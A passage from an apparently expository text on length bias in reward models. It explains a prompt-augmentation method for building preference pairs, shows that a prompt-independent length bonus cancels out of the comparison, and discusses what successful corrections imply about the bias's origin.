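This is the probability that answer $y$ suits prompt $x_1$ better than prompt $x_2$. For each original pair, the method adds a length requirement to the prompt in two ways. One is a requirement the chosen answer presumably fails, so that answer should score higher with the plain prompt. The other is a requirement the rejected answer presumably meets, so that answer should score higher with the requirement than without it. The method needs no rater or rewriting model, so it avoids the problems with edited text.

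The formula also shows a limit. Suppose a reward is the sum of a part that depends only on the answer and a part that depends on how the answer fits the prompt, $r(x,y)=g(y)+h(x,y)$. Then

$$r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y)=h(x_1,y)-h(x_2,y)$$

and $g(y)$ cancels. If the reward model gives every long answer a bonus, that bonus is in $g$, and the new pairs neither reward nor penalize it. Any reduction in length bias has to come indirectly. For example, the network may learn to treat length as something the prompt asks for, and then rely on it less when the prompt doesn't mention it.

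The indirect effect is strong if the results from Cai and colleagues hold. They report that their reward models outperform both ODIN and random pairing across several model families and sizes, and that their version of DPO gives the shortest and highest-quality answers of the methods compared.

### What a successful correction implies

Reducing a length preference by adding pairs shows that data can change the preference, but not that data caused it. A thousand pairs in which the padded answer is rejected will push a reward model away from padding whether its preference came from raters, from pretraining or from how easily the network detects length. Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction, for example, worked even though the Skywork labels apparently didn't cause the models' preference.

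The RLCD result is a little more informative because balancing and random pairing started from the same data and base model. Adding a quarter more data about relevance lowered the correlation to 0.43, so the correlation that remained after balancing was not a fixed property of the network. This is consistent with reward models relying on length when they have few other clear features to learn from. It is equally consistent with a model that rewards length as much as before but now also rewards relevance. Measuring how many points each extra token adds to the score, before and after random pairing, would distinguish the two explanations.
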